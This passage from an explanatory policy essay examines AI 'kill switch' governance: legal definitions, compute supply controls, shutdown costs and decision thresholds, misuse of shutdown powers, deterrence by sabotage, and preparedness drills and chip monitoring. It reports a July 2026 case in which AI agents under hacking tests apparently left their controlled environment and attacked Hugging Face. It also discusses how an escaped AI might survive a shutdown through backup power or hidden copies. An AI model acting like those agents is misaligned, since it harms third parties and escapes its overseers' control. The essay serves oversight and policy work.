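Both the House bill and the EU law define AI as a "machine-based" system. A neuron culture in a CL1 would probably qualify because the box contains electronics and software. A tube of DNA might not, but this matters little for now because DNA networks can barely recognize handwritten digits.

The House bill would also require a company to preserve a system's weights after a shutdown order, presumably so that investigators can examine them. On a GPU server, this means keeping a file. In a neuron culture, the nearest equivalent is the living synapses, so the company might have to disconnect the electrodes and keep the life support running. Cutting all the power could then break the law by destroying the evidence. If the weights are preserved, premise 4, that a stopped system does not resume unless people restart it, also depends on how well the company guards them.

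### Controlling the supply of hardware

Governments can also try to limit who gets the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this and describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. The argument depends on how few companies make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most accelerators, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that influences one of these companies can affect nearly every buyer, but it can't stop buyers from using chips they already own.

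A register of GPUs would miss optical processors, but these still need electronic memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside accelerators, and the example model needs a terabyte of it whether it computes with electrons or light. A register of memory sales might therefore cover optical AI better.

Living hardware has no obvious bottleneck of this kind. Few companies sell computers that contain living neurons, and a regulator could register their customers, but many university laboratories can grow neurons from blood or skin cells and buy electrode arrays. DNA neural networks depend on companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies already check orders for genes from dangerous pathogens, but the strands of a neural network would not match those genes.

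### The July 2026 incident

Laws and supply controls are of little use if nobody knows which system to stop. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 20 the company found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

The source of the attack was discovered nine days after the attack began, when it had already been over for a week. A faster switch would have made no difference during those nine days, because the company that controlled the switch didn't know there was a reason to use it.

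These dates suggest that detecting the agents took longer than authorizing the shutdown, though they don't show how long authorization took once OpenAI had identified the agents. The developer controlled the hardware and had no commercial reason to keep the agents running. Both steps could be slower when stopping the AI means cutting off paying customers.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the AI Kill Switch Act to this incident, but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were being tested on their hacking skills. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but that would be difficult to settle during an attack.

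The House bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI could have waited until August 4. California's experts recommend 48 hours, which would have meant July 22. Neither deadline helps until a company realizes that its system is responsible. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that California's current law, SB 53, sets a high bar for the incidents companies must report, so it doesn't cover many such cases.

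Companies may be growing more willing to shut down suspicious systems. CalMatters reports that in November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, leaving such a system running will become more expensive, which partly answers Vermeer's point about incentives.

### What a shutdown costs

A data center that draws 100 megawatts runs about 71,000 accelerators if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. If each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, a day without power costs the owner about $5 million in lost rent.

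Customers could lose much more. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government orders shut. The House bill is meant to reduce their losses by having the Secretary consider whether users could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. That could work after a software shutdown, because the same servers can run the earlier version, but after a power cut that version would need servers somewhere else.

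In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, stopped more than 600 computer systems. The fire directly damaged fewer than a hundred of them, and operators shut down most of the others as a precaution. The shutdown disrupted post office banking and many other public services, some of which took weeks to return. Shutting down a data center that serves hospitals could delay treatment.

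These costs affect how sure officials should be before they act. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is dangerous, *L* the harm it would do, *q* the chance that the cutoff would prevent that harm, and *C* the cost of the cutoff. Cutting the power is worthwhile on average if:

p × q × L > C, or p > C / (q × L)

Suppose a cutoff costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of preventing $1 billion in harm if the AI is dangerous. Officials should then act if they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is dangerous. If the cutoff were certain to work, the threshold would be 5%. The possibility of backup power or hidden copies therefore makes early action harder to justify, because it lowers the chance that the cutoff will work.

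Even a 10% chance is hard to establish from an automatic alarm. Suppose a million agents are running and ten are dangerous. An alarm that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless agents would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so an agent that set it off would have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous. At those odds, suspending the agent's account, which might cost $10,000, is easily worthwhile, but cutting power to the whole data center is not. This is why the gradual measures in the House bill make sense, provided officials don't spend days on each step while the AI spreads.

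### Misuse of the switch

In December 2015, hackers took over equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and used remote controls to open breakers, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. A switch that somebody has to push by hand avoids this risk of remote attack.

Governments could misuse a shutdown power too. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or school exams. An official might similarly call an AI service dangerous because it helps journalists or belongs to a political opponent. The House bill offers some protection because the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress and the company could appeal to a federal court. But an appeal could take months, and the bill lacks the requirement, recommended by California's experts, that an order end when the danger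 does.

Foreign governments might cut the power without any legal authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a major state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain decisive power through it. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to bombing data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

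If they are right, premise 6 doesn't depend only on the owner or the owner's government, because a frightened rival might act when neither would. Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or stable. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is to superhuman AI, since an important advance may be a better training method, which satellites can't photograph. A state could then attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

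Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage may only delay the project. The weights can survive on disks elsewhere, and a country that expects an attack has good reason to spread its computers out, put them underground and give them private power plants. Those precautions would also make it harder for the country's own officials to stop an AI that had escaped control.

### Preparing before an emergency

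Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and include too little about how to carry out the decision. Much of the preparation is cheap and doesn't require officials to predict how dangerous AI will become. A colocation company (one that rents space for other firms' servers) could put a clause in its contracts that lets it cut a tenant's power after a specified warning. A developer that licenses its model could insist on the right to stop copies of it, which the developer in Colgan and colleagues' scenario lacked. Officials could keep a list of people they can reach at any hour at each large site.

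Much of the research on loss of control is about preparing to respond to it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from RAND, covers detecting an incident, alerting the right people and containing the system. Any of these steps can fail even if the power switch works. A useful drill would start with an ambiguous warning and measure the time until the last chip stops, including the hours people spend arguing about whether the warning is real.

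Somebody independent also has to check the results. California's experts recommend that large developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* reports that Newsom's order had raised the idea of an outside organization continuously verifying the switch. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. To reduce that pressure, California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

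Stopping one AI is much easier than stopping dangerous AI work everywhere, which several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley want governments to be able to do. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis write that a coordinated halt would require governments to know where AI chips are, control the production of new ones, monitor how chips are used, and keep dangerous models from spreading.

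Some of this needs no new technology. Inspectors can visit large data centers and count their chips, manufacturers have sales records, and factories for advanced chips are too big and specialized to hide easily. Tracking chips after a sale is less mature, but in late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers. Methods for monitoring what a chip computes without exposing the owner's secrets are the least developed. Developers can record a chip's work, but an inspector also has to be sure the record is complete and the owner hasn't altered it.
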